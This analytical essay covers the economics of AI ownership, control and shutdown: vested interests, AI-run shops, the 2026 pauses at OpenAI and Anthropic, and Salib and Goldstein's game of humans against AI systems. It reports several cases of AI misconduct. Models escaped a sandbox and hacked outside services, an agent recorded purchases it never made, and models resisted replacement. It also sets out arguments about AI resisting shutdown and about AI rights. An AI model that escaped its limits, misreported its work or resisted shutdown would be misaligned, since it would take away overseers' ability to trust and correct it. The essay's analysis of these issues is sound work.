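The same economy can settle into permanent growth or permanent stagnation, depending on how many people have invested in old skills at the start. In Krusell and Rios-Rull's later *Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth* (1996), the economy goes through a long cycle instead. Earlier innovators get new technologies prohibited, and innovation resumes only after those innovators have left the economy.

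Prescott and Parente (1999), in *Monopoly Rights*, study groups that control something an industry needs, such as a type of labour. A group that is the only seller of its services to every firm using a certain process can profit from keeping an inferior process in use. They calculate that ending such arrangements could roughly triple output without more workers or machines. The figure comes from a model, but it suggests that interest groups could keep a country poor even if they had no wish to rule it.

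Acemoglu and Robinson object that a group strong enough to stop a technology should also be strong enough to tax it. They imagine a monopolist who controls the government, collects 50 in taxes from citizens and earns 10 from an old technology. He could instead let in a rival with a better technology and collect 15 by taxing it. If his power is safe, he lets the rival in and receives 65 instead of 60.

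Now suppose he keeps power with probability 0.9 if he blocks the rival and 0.6 if he does not. Blocking is worth 0.9 × 50 + 10 = 55, where the 10 is his monopoly profit, which he keeps even if he loses office. Letting the rival in is worth 0.6 × 65 = 39. He would therefore pay up to 16 to keep the rival out, even though he could profit from the better technology if his power were safe.

The objection fails if the government has no practical way to collect the gains or pass them on. Krusell and Rios-Rull assume that voters cannot arrange compensation, and they admit that their predictions might change if voters could. In his *Nobel Lecture* (2025), Acemoglu accepts that when a government has few ways to tax and redistribute, powerful groups may resist a technology to protect their income. Both explanations can therefore be true, in different places or even of the same group.

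Money may be enough for a group that fears losing income, if somebody can deliver it. A group that fears losing power also needs some assurance that it will still be able to collect payments in ten or twenty years.

The second problem gets worse the more an elite cares about the future. Suppose that an elite receives 10 a year under the old technology, would receive 12 a year under a new one, and would receive only 4 a year if it lost power. If it accepts the new technology, it receives 12 this year and then faces a 50% chance of losing power for good. In Acemoglu's model of this choice, the elite accepts only if it values next year's income at less than half of this year's. A family that plans to keep its estate for generations would therefore refuse, while an official who expects to retire soon might accept.

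Acemoglu adds that an elite may look for a form of the technology that it can control. It may accept a smaller gain if its own members own the new businesses, as happened when Egyptian generals became business owners. Owners of older capital today could likewise buy shares in AI companies, or demand shares in return for their support, instead of trying to block those companies.

### Copyright and electricity

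AI firms need some existing assets, such as books to train on and power stations to run their computers. An owner who refuses to supply them may be trying to block AI or may just want a better price. If a large enough payment would change the owner's mind, and the owner can count on receiving it, the dispute is about price.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, filed in 2024, three writers sued Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, for copying their books without permission. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training the models on books was fair use, an exception to American copyright, but that this did not excuse Anthropic for building a library out of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to destroy the pirated files and pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, but it kept its models.

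Some authors object to AI training at any price, and for them the settlement was a poor substitute for a right to refuse, which the ruling did not give them. If other courts agree with Alsup, an AI company will need only to buy a copy of a book to train on it. Otherwise, copyright holders will be able to veto training, although many would probably sell licences.

A dispute over electricity in Pennsylvania had a similar outcome. Talen Energy, the main owner of the Susquehanna nuclear plant, planned to supply a neighbouring Amazon data centre directly. Exelon and American Electric Power, which own power lines in the region, objected that the data centre would benefit from the grid while other customers paid for it. In November 2024 the federal energy regulator rejected a change that would have allowed the plant to send the data centre more power directly. Seven months later, Talen and Amazon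 announced a larger contract, for up to 1,920 megawatts, to be delivered over the grid. The new arrangement met much of the line owners' objection without stopping the data centre.

Neither case involved the political replacement effect, because the authors and the power companies do not run the government. Courts and regulators could make the AI firms pay. People who oppose a data centre near their homes may be harder to satisfy, since many of them have nothing to sell.

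Power station owners will keep their leverage over AI companies longer than authors will. A company needs a book only while it is training a model, and the author cannot remove it afterwards. But the company needs electricity for as long as the model runs, so power station owners can ask for a higher price each time a contract ends. If power stays scarce, they may collect much of the income from AI, which would give them a strong reason to want more AI.

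Owners of assets that AI makes less valuable have no such reason. Suppose a city's taxi companies face a foreign firm with self-driving cars. The city could in theory let the cars in, tax the profits and compensate the companies, but profits booked abroad may be very hard to tax. A ban is much easier to enforce. The companies could then push for one simply to protect their income, even if nobody in the city government feared for their own position.

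## How owners can lose control of firms that machines run

AI owners who overcome opposition from landlords, taxi companies and power station operators may still lose control of what they own. At Tern, the invented delivery company, the trustee kept every share while an AI system took over the decisions and the system's supplier took a growing part of the profit. Many people expect human owners as a group to do better. They imagine an economy in which machines do all the work and humans live off the returns, as landlords live off rent.

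The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in May 2024 that even if humans start out with all the capital and nobody uses force, they will probably end up with a small part of the economy and little say over the rest.

### Why owning capital may not be enough

Millidge bases his argument on the landed aristocracy, which owned most of Europe's capital and controlled its politics before the Industrial Revolution, but lost its dominance within 100 to 200 years. He gives several reasons for the decline and expects them to apply to the human owners of an AI economy.

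Capital once consisted mostly of farmland, then shifted toward factories and railways, which earned more and could expand much faster. People who own today's assets could likewise find that the most valuable assets in an AI economy are ones they neither own nor understand.

Owners could try to buy a small stake in every firm. Millidge thinks this is impractical, because most of the growth in an economic revolution goes to new firms, while index funds mainly hold established ones and most savers cannot buy into young private companies. Some fast-growing firms also need so little outside money that their founders keep most of the shares.

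Even an owner of the right assets loses part of the return to someone or something else, a loss called leakage. Suppose a landlord has three identical factory sites, and the three industrialists who want them would pay at most £100, £300 and £500. If he knew this, he could charge each of them the maximum and collect £900. If he has to set a single price, his best choice is £300, which two of them will pay. He then collects £600, and one industrialist keeps £200 that he would have been willing to pay. Feudal landlords lost less this way because they knew what a field would yield and their tenants had nowhere else to go, but few of them could judge what a factory would earn.

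The industrialist can put his £200 into another factory, so the leak grows with the economy.

### How fast a leak adds up

Millidge claims that a leak of even 1% would steadily dilute the original owners. He gives no formula, so the arithmetic here is only an illustration. Suppose that all capital earns the same return and that everyone reinvests all of it. Total capital grows by *g* in each round, and a fraction *l* of the return on human-owned capital leaks to machines. Human-owned capital then grows by only *g*(1 − *l*), so each round multiplies the human share of the total by

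(1 + g(1 − l)) / (1 + g) = 1 − gl/(1 + g)

If the economy doubles each round, *g* is 1. A 1% leak then multiplies the human share by 0.995 per round, so the share halves in about 138 rounds. With a 50% leak, it halves in about 2.4 rounds. Millidge's wording implies a faster decline, with a 1% leak halving the share in 69 rounds, because he applies the leak to all capital and not just the new return.

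If each round lasts a year, the human share halves in the following times:

| Growth per year | 1% leakage | 10% leakage | 50% leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2,380 years | 238 years | 47 years |
| 30% | 300 years | 30 years | 5.7 years |
| 100% | 138 years | 13.5 years | 2.4 years |

So a small leak hardly matters at today's growth rates, but if the leak is large and the economy grows fast, humans could lose most of their share within a decade. Millidge guesses that established owners now capture less than half of new value, which would put the economy in the last column. He does not measure this, though, and the rest of that value now goes to other people.

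Owners could also become far richer while their share of total wealth shrank. After ten rounds of 100% growth with 50% leakage, human wealth would be about 58 times as large and total wealth 1,024 times as large, so humans would hold less than 6% of the total. They could buy much more of anything that machines make cheaply. But if the price of land rose in line with total wealth, they could afford only about 6% as much land as before.

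### Testing the comparison with the aristocracy

British history fits this pattern fairly well, since landowners were still getting richer while industry was overtaking them. Some noble families invested in industry and are still wealthy. But the families who kept their money are a biased sample. Revolutions in France and Russia ruined many nobles, more through force than through leakage.

The comparison is a weaker guide to what machines would do. The industrialists who displaced the aristocracy wanted to get rich, and they could own factories and keep the profits. An AI system that worked faithfully for its owner would be more like an industrialist who gave everything he earned to the local duke, and a duke with enough such industrialists would have had little to fear from industry.

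Industrialists could also negotiate good terms because they were few and many landlords had sites to let. Copies of AI software, by contrast, would be plentiful. If software outgrew hardware, as it may in the production model of Growiec and colleagues, the owners of hardware would have the stronger bargaining position. The history is therefore a good warning to people whose assets give them little bargaining power, but it is poor evidence that humans as a whole would lose out to machines.

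### Whether machines can own anything

Income can pass from owners to machines only if machines can hold property, in law or in practice. Otherwise, any income one owner loses goes to other people. When Tern's supplier raises its fee, the extra money goes to the supplier's shareholders, and the human share of the economy stays the same.

Existing law does not let an AI system own property, even if people call it the owner. The website of Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, describes the shop as "AI-owned" and carries a motto signed "Luna, Owner". Luna is an AI agent, and the start-up Andon Labs signed the lease and supplied the money, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an earlier experiment with a shop in the company's office, the instructions also called the AI model the owner.

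The law could change to give AI agents their own legal form. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes one, the "A-corp", which would have human owners. The paper considers the objection that A-corps would speed up the loss of human power, and answers that the returns from automation have to flow somewhere and that people can still vote and regulate AI. A human owner would also have little reason to let an AI system spend the company's assets on its own aims, but this offers some protection only if the owner notices the spending.

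An AI system could hold property in practice without any change in the law. It might use the name and bank account of a willing human, or manage a fortune under a dead billionaire's instructions that nobody has authority to change. The person with legal title might be content to take a fee without asking what the system does with the property.

Growiec and colleagues consider what would happen if transformative AI respected human property but also built up physical capital of its own. They expect two economies to grow side by side. The human economy's share of the total would shrink towards zero, even though humans could keep everything they own today. Inequality among humans might remain fairly limited.

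### Managers who know more than owners

A principal-agent problem arises when an owner cannot fully see or direct what a manager or machine does on their behalf. Investors already have this problem with human managers. Millidge points out that a manager concentrates on one company, while an investor may hold small stakes in hundreds and understand none of them well. He thinks ownership mostly protects investors against the worst abuses and gives them little further control. He expects the problem to become much worse with AI managers, which could work faster and know more than their owners.

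Owners with larger stakes have more reason to keep managers in check. Suppose a manager is about to waste £1 million, and an investigation that would stop him costs £50,000. The investigation would save an investor with 1% of the company £10,000 and an investor with 60% £600,000, so only the larger investor would pay for it. Concentrated ownership therefore makes it easier for AI owners to control their managers, even though it leaves everyone else with less influence.

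Paying for an investigation doesn't help if nobody can understand the findings. An AI system that made thousands of decisions an hour would be too fast for a human to check, so its owner would need a second AI system to supervise it and would then have to trust that one.

### AI agents in charge of shops

Anthropic tried this kind of supervision in its San Francisco office, where an AI agent called Claudius ran a small shop. Claudius lost money at first, partly because employees talked it into selling goods below cost. This was leakage too, because customers got money that should have gone to the owner.

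Anthropic then gave Claudius an AI boss, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets. Claudius needed Cash's approval for financial decisions. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Losses became rare, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite Cash. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses. Better tools and a rule that Claudius must check prices and delivery times before promising anything seem to have helped more.

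Humans could still overrule the agents. Claudius could not pay for stock, so it had to ask a person before each purchase. An employee stopped the two agents from agreeing to buy onions at a price fixed in advance, which a 1958 American law forbids. When another employee persuaded Claudius that a colleague had been elected chief executive, the people overseeing the project took back control.

Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment, opened Andon Market in April 2026. Observer reports that Andon Labs took a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a company credit card. If the rent came out of the $100,000, rent alone would use it up in just over 13 months. Luna hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

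In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna did so only after being reminded of a policy it had written and lost track of. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop except to advertise Andon Labs. A month later, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a report from the news site SFGate that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

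Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, where the AI manager, Mona, ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. Mona then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, and the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Willison (2026) quotes the company's account, in which the baristas put the strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. But the café passed a Swedish labour inspection, Lichtenberg reports.

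Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, told Lichtenberg that he doubted humans could run a vending machine much better than AI, though he admits that shops and cafés are harder. In a test with about 25 journalists, one of his agents, Vendo, lost track of orders when many requests arrived together, and recorded some purchases that it had not made. An owner who relied on those records would have believed that Vendo had made those purchases.

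One of the journalists asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control to a human, and it refused. A shop agent that gave up control to any customer who asked would be useless, and Vendo had also rejected a forged letter that claimed official approval for a request. It would be more worrying if Vendo refused to shut down and hand over control when Andon Labs asked.

Andon Labs says that it monitors every interaction, which is feasible for researchers with a few small businesses. The owner of a thousand shops would be tempted to save the expense. Tests of business skill do not show how much supervision an agent needs. In *AutoVend* (2026), an AI agent runs 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days and is told to finish with the highest possible net assets. A high score would suggest that the agent can make money, but the owner would still not know how easy the agent was to overrule.

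### When one owner resists alone

An owner who wants to keep humans in charge also has to consider competitors. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) cite Millidge's argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The title refers to a wider process, the slow loss of human influence as machines replace people in the economy, the state and culture, without a sudden takeover. Like 80,000 Hours, Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to have less reason to look after people they no longer need. They extend this argument to companies, which have so far depended on human workers and customers.

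Competition can cause owners to lose control even if no AI system plans it. If AI makes better and faster decisions, a firm that keeps strict human oversight will lose market share to firms that do not. Suppose two delivery companies start at the same size. One lets AI decide everything and grows by 10% a year, while the other pays people to approve the decisions and grows by 8%. After 30 years, the cautious company has 37% of their combined business. If human approval slowed its growth to 2% a year, it would have only 9%.

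Firms may also stop training people for jobs that they expect machines to take. An owner who later wanted to put humans back in charge might find that nobody had learned the work, much as nobody at Tern remembered how to plan its routes.

A law that required every firm to keep humans in charge would protect cautious owners from domestic rivals, but not from foreign ones. Kulveit and colleagues think governments face the same competitive pressure, because a country that relies on human officials and soldiers could fall behind one that relies on AI. They suggest compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI ownership of assets, and progressive taxes on AI revenue. They expect such measures to delay the loss of human control at best, since firms and countries have more reason to evade a rule the more it holds them back.

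The argument holds only if human oversight is a handicap, but in the experiments with shops it was often an advantage. Human checks prevented an illegal contract and could have kept the café from wasting some eggs. That could change as AI systems improve, but as long as they make expensive mistakes, owners who supervise them closely may do better than those who don't.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption. A war, a financial crisis or successful resistance could interrupt it. If progress stopped while firms still needed people for some essential tasks, those people would keep part of their leverage.

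### Whether owners could act together

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. He sees no reason why competition should force an owner to give up her assets, even though it may force her to leave decisions to her AI systems. She can let them make as much money as possible without supervision and still collect the profit.

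He adds that AI systems might save little even if they earned wages. As long as an AI worker earned more than it cost to run, firms would have reason to copy it, and wages would fall towards the running cost. If wages stayed higher, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to humans.

The leakage arithmetic supports him if the tax covers the return on machines' capital as well as their wages. If a government taxes all machine income at a rate *t* and humans invest the proceeds, the human share stops falling at *t*/(*t* + *l*(1 − *t*)), where *l* is the leakage rate. With a 50% tax, it settles at 99% if leakage is 1%, and at 67% if leakage is 50%. A tax on the leak alone would only slow the decline. But either tax works only if the government can collect it and still wants to spend it on people, which is less certain if the state no longer needs its citizens.

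Owners might not need to understand the daily work of their firms to stay in control. Most shareholders today have little idea what their companies are doing, and the companies still make money for them. An owner who disliked the results could give the AI system new orders or replace it, but he would need honest information to know when to do so. If the system also kept the accounts, as Vendo kept its purchase records, the owner might learn of a problem only after the money had gone. Even an owner who saw the problem might not act if fixing it meant losing his customers.

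Davidson thinks the leaders of powerful states and top AI companies would be especially hard to displace, unless their AI systems were misaligned, meaning they pursued aims their developers did not intend. Only a few dozen people would have to cooperate, and truthful AI advisers could warn them that they were about to lose power. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, so each could punish the others for breaking an agreement.

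Suppose two leaders agree to keep humans in charge. Each receives 10 a year if both keep the agreement and 8 if neither does. A leader who secretly puts machines in charge receives 14 in the first year. The other then does the same, and both receive 8 from then on. Each leader does better by keeping the agreement if income next year is worth more than two-thirds as much to them as the same income this year. But if a one-year lead allowed the cheat to keep receiving 14 permanently, cheating would always be the better choice. A leader who thought AI could produce such a lead would have good reason not to trust the other.

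In notes he calls very rough, Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. But an extreme concentration of power among humans would hardly reassure most people.

Davidson also tries to make the best case against his own view. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies spread across several rival blocs, with hundreds of smaller firms adapting their systems. Firms gain an advantage from AI systems that are not fully loyal but do not seek power. People get used to letting these systems spend some resources on the systems' own aims, and choose AI advisers that play down the danger. More careful people use AI less, so their share of wealth shrinks. Most owners could still resist, but they no longer want to. Davidson found this story more convincing than he had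 expected.

### Whether a smaller share would be a loss

Davidson thinks that handing decisions to AI could be good for humans if the AI were well aligned, because humans are often selfish and incompetent. Matthew Barnett goes further and argues that humans need not regret losing most of their share to AI systems with aims of their own, as long as the change is peaceful. He excludes cases in which AI systems steal human wealth or make the planet uninhabitable. Many aristocrats lived comfortably after their class lost its dominance, and he thinks individual humans could do the same.

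He also argues on moral grounds that a sufficiently sophisticated AI system would deserve freedom similar to what people give children, who are allowed to grow up, make their own choices and become powerful. He thinks this depends on the kind of mind the system has, not on whether that mind is biological. His argument is much weaker if AI systems have no experiences or preferences that matter morally, and nobody has established that they do. Even if AI systems do have them, humans would need some assurance that the peace would last after they could no longer defend themselves.

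Barnett also has a practical reason for offering AI systems legal rights. A system that could own property and make contracts might achieve its goals through trade, while one without rights might have to rebel. If he is right, AI owners must either let their systems own property and lose part of the return, or refuse and risk a conflict. A tax on machine income would make the first option less costly, but only while humans could enforce it.

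## What it takes to switch off machines an economy depends on

An owner who can no longer follow what an AI system is doing may still be able to switch it off, and a government might order the owner to do so. Before acting, either one has to know whether it has the authority, how much the shutdown would reduce output, how much harm it would prevent, and whether rivals would switch off their systems too.

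### What a month's stop costs

Dependence is the share of output that an economy would lose if its machines stopped. If dependence is *D* and the stop lasts *m* months, the loss as a share of a year's output is

D × m/12

The percentages in this table are illustrations and do not describe any real country:

| Dependence | One-month stop | Three-month stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.17% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 1.7% | 5% |
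| 60% | 5% | 15% |

A loss of 0.17% would be hard to spot in the annual statistics, but one of 5% would be worse than in 2009, when American output fell by less than 3% during a financial crisis.

An economy's dependence on machines is hard to measure. Counting only what the machines produce themselves understates it if other firms need their output. Suppose that machines produce 2% of output, and that firms producing another 10% cannot work without them. Switching the machines off for a month would then reduce the year's output by 1%, six times the loss from the machines' own production alone.

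The gap can be much larger. In the production model of Growiec and colleagues, with the same illustrative numbers as before, AI software receives about 3% of income when the amount of AI reaches 100. Switching it off would cut output by 79%, because people would have to do all the thinking for the physical capital that software had been directing. A one-month shutdown would reduce a year's output by 6.6%, whereas a loss in proportion to the software's share of income would be about 0.25%. The revenue of AI companies is therefore a poor guide to how much an economy depends on them.

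Some losses are smaller than the formula implies. A factory that closes for a month can make up part of the lost work with extra shifts, and firms that know about a shutdown in advance can build up stocks.

### An accidental stop in 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Microsoft Windows, and many crashed and could not restart. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but these included computers at airlines, banks and hospitals. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

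CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its loss at $500 million. Delta had planes and pilots, but its software for matching crews to flights could not keep up with the changes. Nearly all of this loss came after the withdrawal, and recovering from a month-long shutdown of AI systems could likewise take much longer than a month.

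A planned shutdown would probably do less damage than an accident. But Delta still employed people who knew how to run an airline, whereas nobody at Tern remembered how to plan the routes.

### Who can order a stop, and when it is worth the cost

The law gives an AI system's owner the first say in whether to switch it off. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that owners may limit, change or delete their AI systems as they please, and that courts and police will back them. A customer can stop using a system but cannot switch it off for everyone else. A government needs either the owner's agreement or a law that allows it to order a shutdown.

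The owner of an AI system does not bear the whole cost of switching it off. Suppose an AI company earns £1 million a day from customers who would lose £10 million a day without its system. If the company looks only at its own accounts, it may switch the system off too readily. But it may keep the system running too long if the danger falls mainly on people who are neither owners nor customers.

Stopping the machines is worthwhile for the country as a whole if the probability of a disaster, multiplied by the harm the stop would prevent, exceeds the lost output. Suppose a month's stop would prevent a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening. If 2% of output depends on the machines, the stop is worthwhile when the disaster would cost more than about 17% of a year's output. If 60% of output depends on them, the disaster would have to cost more than five years' output. A government that let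 dependence grow would therefore have to tolerate dangers that it would once have shut the machines down to avoid.

The calculation also assumes that the stop prevents the disaster for good. If engineers fix nothing during the month, the stop may only postpone it.

### Why nobody wants to stop alone

Suppose two AI firms each earn 10 a month. A month's stop costs a firm 4 in lost sales, and if only one firm stops, another 3 moves to its rival as customers switch. Each firm that keeps its machines running also causes an expected harm of 4 to itself and 4 to the other. The results are as follows, with Firm A's first in each pair:

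| | Firm B stops | Firm B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A stops** | 6, 6 | −1, 9 |
| **Firm A continues** | 9, −1 | 2, 2 |

Both firms would rather stop together and get 6 each than continue together and get 2 each. But Firm A gains 3 by continuing, whatever Firm B does. Firm B is in the same position, so without an enforceable agreement, both continue.

A government could fix this with a fine of more than 3 on any firm that continues. Like a rule on human oversight, the fine might not reach foreign rivals. The government would also need a way to check that a firm claiming to have stopped had done so.

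The result changes if most of the danger to a firm comes from its own machines. Suppose Firm A's machines cause it an expected harm of 8, such as through lawsuits and lost trust, and Firm B's machines cause Firm A no harm. If Firm B continues, Firm A gets 2 by continuing and 3 by stopping, so it stops alone even though it loses customers.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both chose to stop some of their own work in 2026. In July OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately suspended research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It allowed some of these runs to resume under tighter controls.

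OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold longer. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it doesn't quantify either. It estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly £20 to every £100 OpenAI spends on computing for the monitored models. A competitor that skips the monitoring avoids this expense, so OpenAI's caution will still put it at a cost disadvantage after training resumes.

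OpenAI's staff now have some of the authority to stop AI activity. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even without proof that it is dangerous.

The pause that OpenAI announced in August was partial. Smaller training runs continued, as did other research and work on products for customers, Fortune reports. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, describes a shift of resources towards safety. OpenAI delayed future models while customers kept the existing ones, so the pause is useful evidence about a company's willingness to lose time, but we can learn little from it about how an economy would cope without AI.

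In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, after barring internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

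OpenAI had teams of AI agents test its defences before it restarted training, and it expects that models will soon do most of its security work. A company that uses some models to guard others would lose that protection if it switched them all off.

Outsiders have had trouble checking the repairs. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they reported in October, according to The Straits Times. A competitor or regulator who couldn't verify such fixes would find it hard to judge whether a pause had made anything safer.

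Fewer details are public about two other stops. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The immediate cost was whatever the model would have earned. Anthropic's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* disclosed that the company had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

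These companies stopped without a general agreement, which suggests that a company can stop alone when its own systems cause the trouble and the stop is short. Stopping alone does little about other companies' systems. In August, OpenAI's chief scientist told reporters there was an urgent need "to prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

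### When AI systems expect to be switched off

The calculations so far assume that the machines stay off once somebody switches them off. Salib and Goldstein consider AI systems that could anticipate a decision to switch them off and act first. They focus on systems with roughly human abilities, because humans can control much weaker systems and could do little about much stronger ones.

The conflict starts with an ordinary business decision to replace an AI system. If the system's aims overlap with its owner's by 40%, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the owner has good reason to switch the first one off. The system cannot achieve its aims if it is off, so it has a reason to prevent the shutdown. In some experiments AI models have resisted attempts to replace them, but nobody knows whether more capable systems would resist a real shutdown.

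In Salib and Goldstein's game, each side can attack the other or ignore it. An attack is an attempt to disable the other side permanently, and for humans this includes switching the AI systems off or retraining them. The first number in each pair is the humans' payoff:

| | AI systems attack | AI systems ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

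Only the order of the payoffs matters. Peace is better for both sides than mutual attack, but each side does better by attacking, whether or not the other attacks. Salib and Goldstein assume that an attacker can seize resources from the other side and that striking first is better than having to defend.

Threats of punishment probably would not help, because the AI systems already expect their owners to switch them off. A legal right to stay switched on would not solve the problem either, because humans would gain by breaking that promise later and the AI systems would know it. The two sides could sign a contract not to fight, but if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

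Salib and Goldstein, like Barnett, propose that AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts. They would also give the systems a right to sue anyone who damages them. A system might then develop a vaccine in return for computing time that it could use for its own aims. Each bargain would be small enough for a court to enforce. In their example, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking a peaceful opponent.

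Salib and Goldstein leave out that people often value future gains less than present ones. They say including this would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if the first trade is worth 3 and each later trade is worth a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ). Peace is the better choice only if this exceeds 5,000, which requires δ to be above 0.9994. At 0.999 the whole series is worth 3,000, so no number of extra trades is enough. The result is the same if neither side discounts the future but each trade has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the last.

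Trade also leaves mutual attack as a possible outcome. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by trading. Suppose lasting trade is worth *V* to each side, and one side believes that the other will trade with probability *p*. It does better by trading if

p > 1,000/(V − 4,000)

If *V* is 5,001, a side has to be 99.9% sure that the other side will trade. If *V* is 6,000, it needs to be only 50% sure, and if *V* is 10,000, only 17%. Two suspicious sides would therefore choose trade only if it were worth much more than attack. Salib and Goldstein want humans to grant the rights early, while AI systems are still weak, to show that humans intend to keep trading.

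### Objections to giving AI systems rights

Salib and Goldstein argue that AI systems would not necessarily stop needing people, and could hire them even if the systems did every job better. They compare such a system to a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 to do it because she can earn $500 in that time. An AI system that was short of computer chips might similarly pay people to maintain its servers and save its computing time for more valuable work.

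Whether an AI system would have a reason to take what people need to live depends on which resources are scarce. People need energy to live, but not AI chips. Salib and Goldstein concede that a system short of energy would have a reason to seize the supply and let people starve. They hope that more capable systems would find new sources of energy, which is possible but not something to rely on.

The rights could also make AI systems more dangerous, since a system with money could buy weapons, political influence or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein answer that, in their model, conflict is almost certain without the rights, so granting them could at worst delay it. But a delay could leave humans much worse off if they might have won the earlier conflict and had no chance in the later one. To reduce the danger, Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems to improve their own abilities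 without human oversight and require them to disclose information to regulators.

A court can enforce such duties only if it knows which system to punish. *How to Count AIs*, a later paper by Salib, Goldstein and a colleague, points out that AI systems can copy themselves, merge and disappear. Punishing the wrong copy would not deter the one that broke the rule.

Another weakness is that the game treats humans as a single player. In practice, the AI owner decides whether to switch a system off, and everyone else shares the danger if the system fights back. Owners also have money to lose, and Salib and Goldstein admit that AI companies are unlikely to give obsolete systems their own bank accounts unless the law requires it.

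The case for rights is weaker if the two sides are not in this kind of conflict. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs are possible and that they chose a case in which cooperation is especially difficult. Their evidence that trade promotes peace also comes from humans. In one randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace.

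An off switch could help keep the peace even if it did not always work. Suppose a conflict would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each side would expect 40%, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each more than that. If a better off switch raised the humans' chance of winning to 70%, the AI systems could expect only 24% from a conflict and would have more reason to avoid one.

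Legal rights would make AI systems harder to switch off, since a system could sue an owner who deleted it. Salib and Goldstein are not very worried about granting rights too soon, because they expect people to unite against AI systems that had done something terrible. That may be true while dependence is low. But if 60% of output depended on the machines, overriding those rights to switch them all off would still mean losing 5% of a year's output for each month the machines were off.

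## How people without capital can press those who own AI

Most people have no shares in an AI company and no authority to switch off its machines. They can still refuse to work, vote out a government, withhold taxes, boycott a company or urge soldiers to disobey orders. They can also threaten to revolt, and ruling groups have sometimes made large concessions to avoid an uprising.

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2005) use the threat of revolt to explain why elites ever give other people the vote. In their theory, a small, rich elite controls the government, but the citizens far outnumber it and can occasionally overthrow it. If AI owners became such an elite, the theory would help predict when they would have to share their income or power.

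### When a revolt pays

A simplified version of the theory needs only three numbers. The elite receives a share *s* of all income, a revolt destroys a share *d* of output, and it succeeds with probability *q*. If the citizens do nothing, they receive 1 − s. If they revolt and win, they share everything that is left, which is 1 − d, and if they lose, they get nothing. On average, a revolt pays if

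q(1 − d) > 1 − s

The table gives the chance of success that the citizens would need:

| Elite's share of income | Revolt destroys 30% of output | Revolt destroys 60% | Revolt destroys 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 86% | Never pays | Never pays |
| 60% | 57% | Never pays | Never pays |
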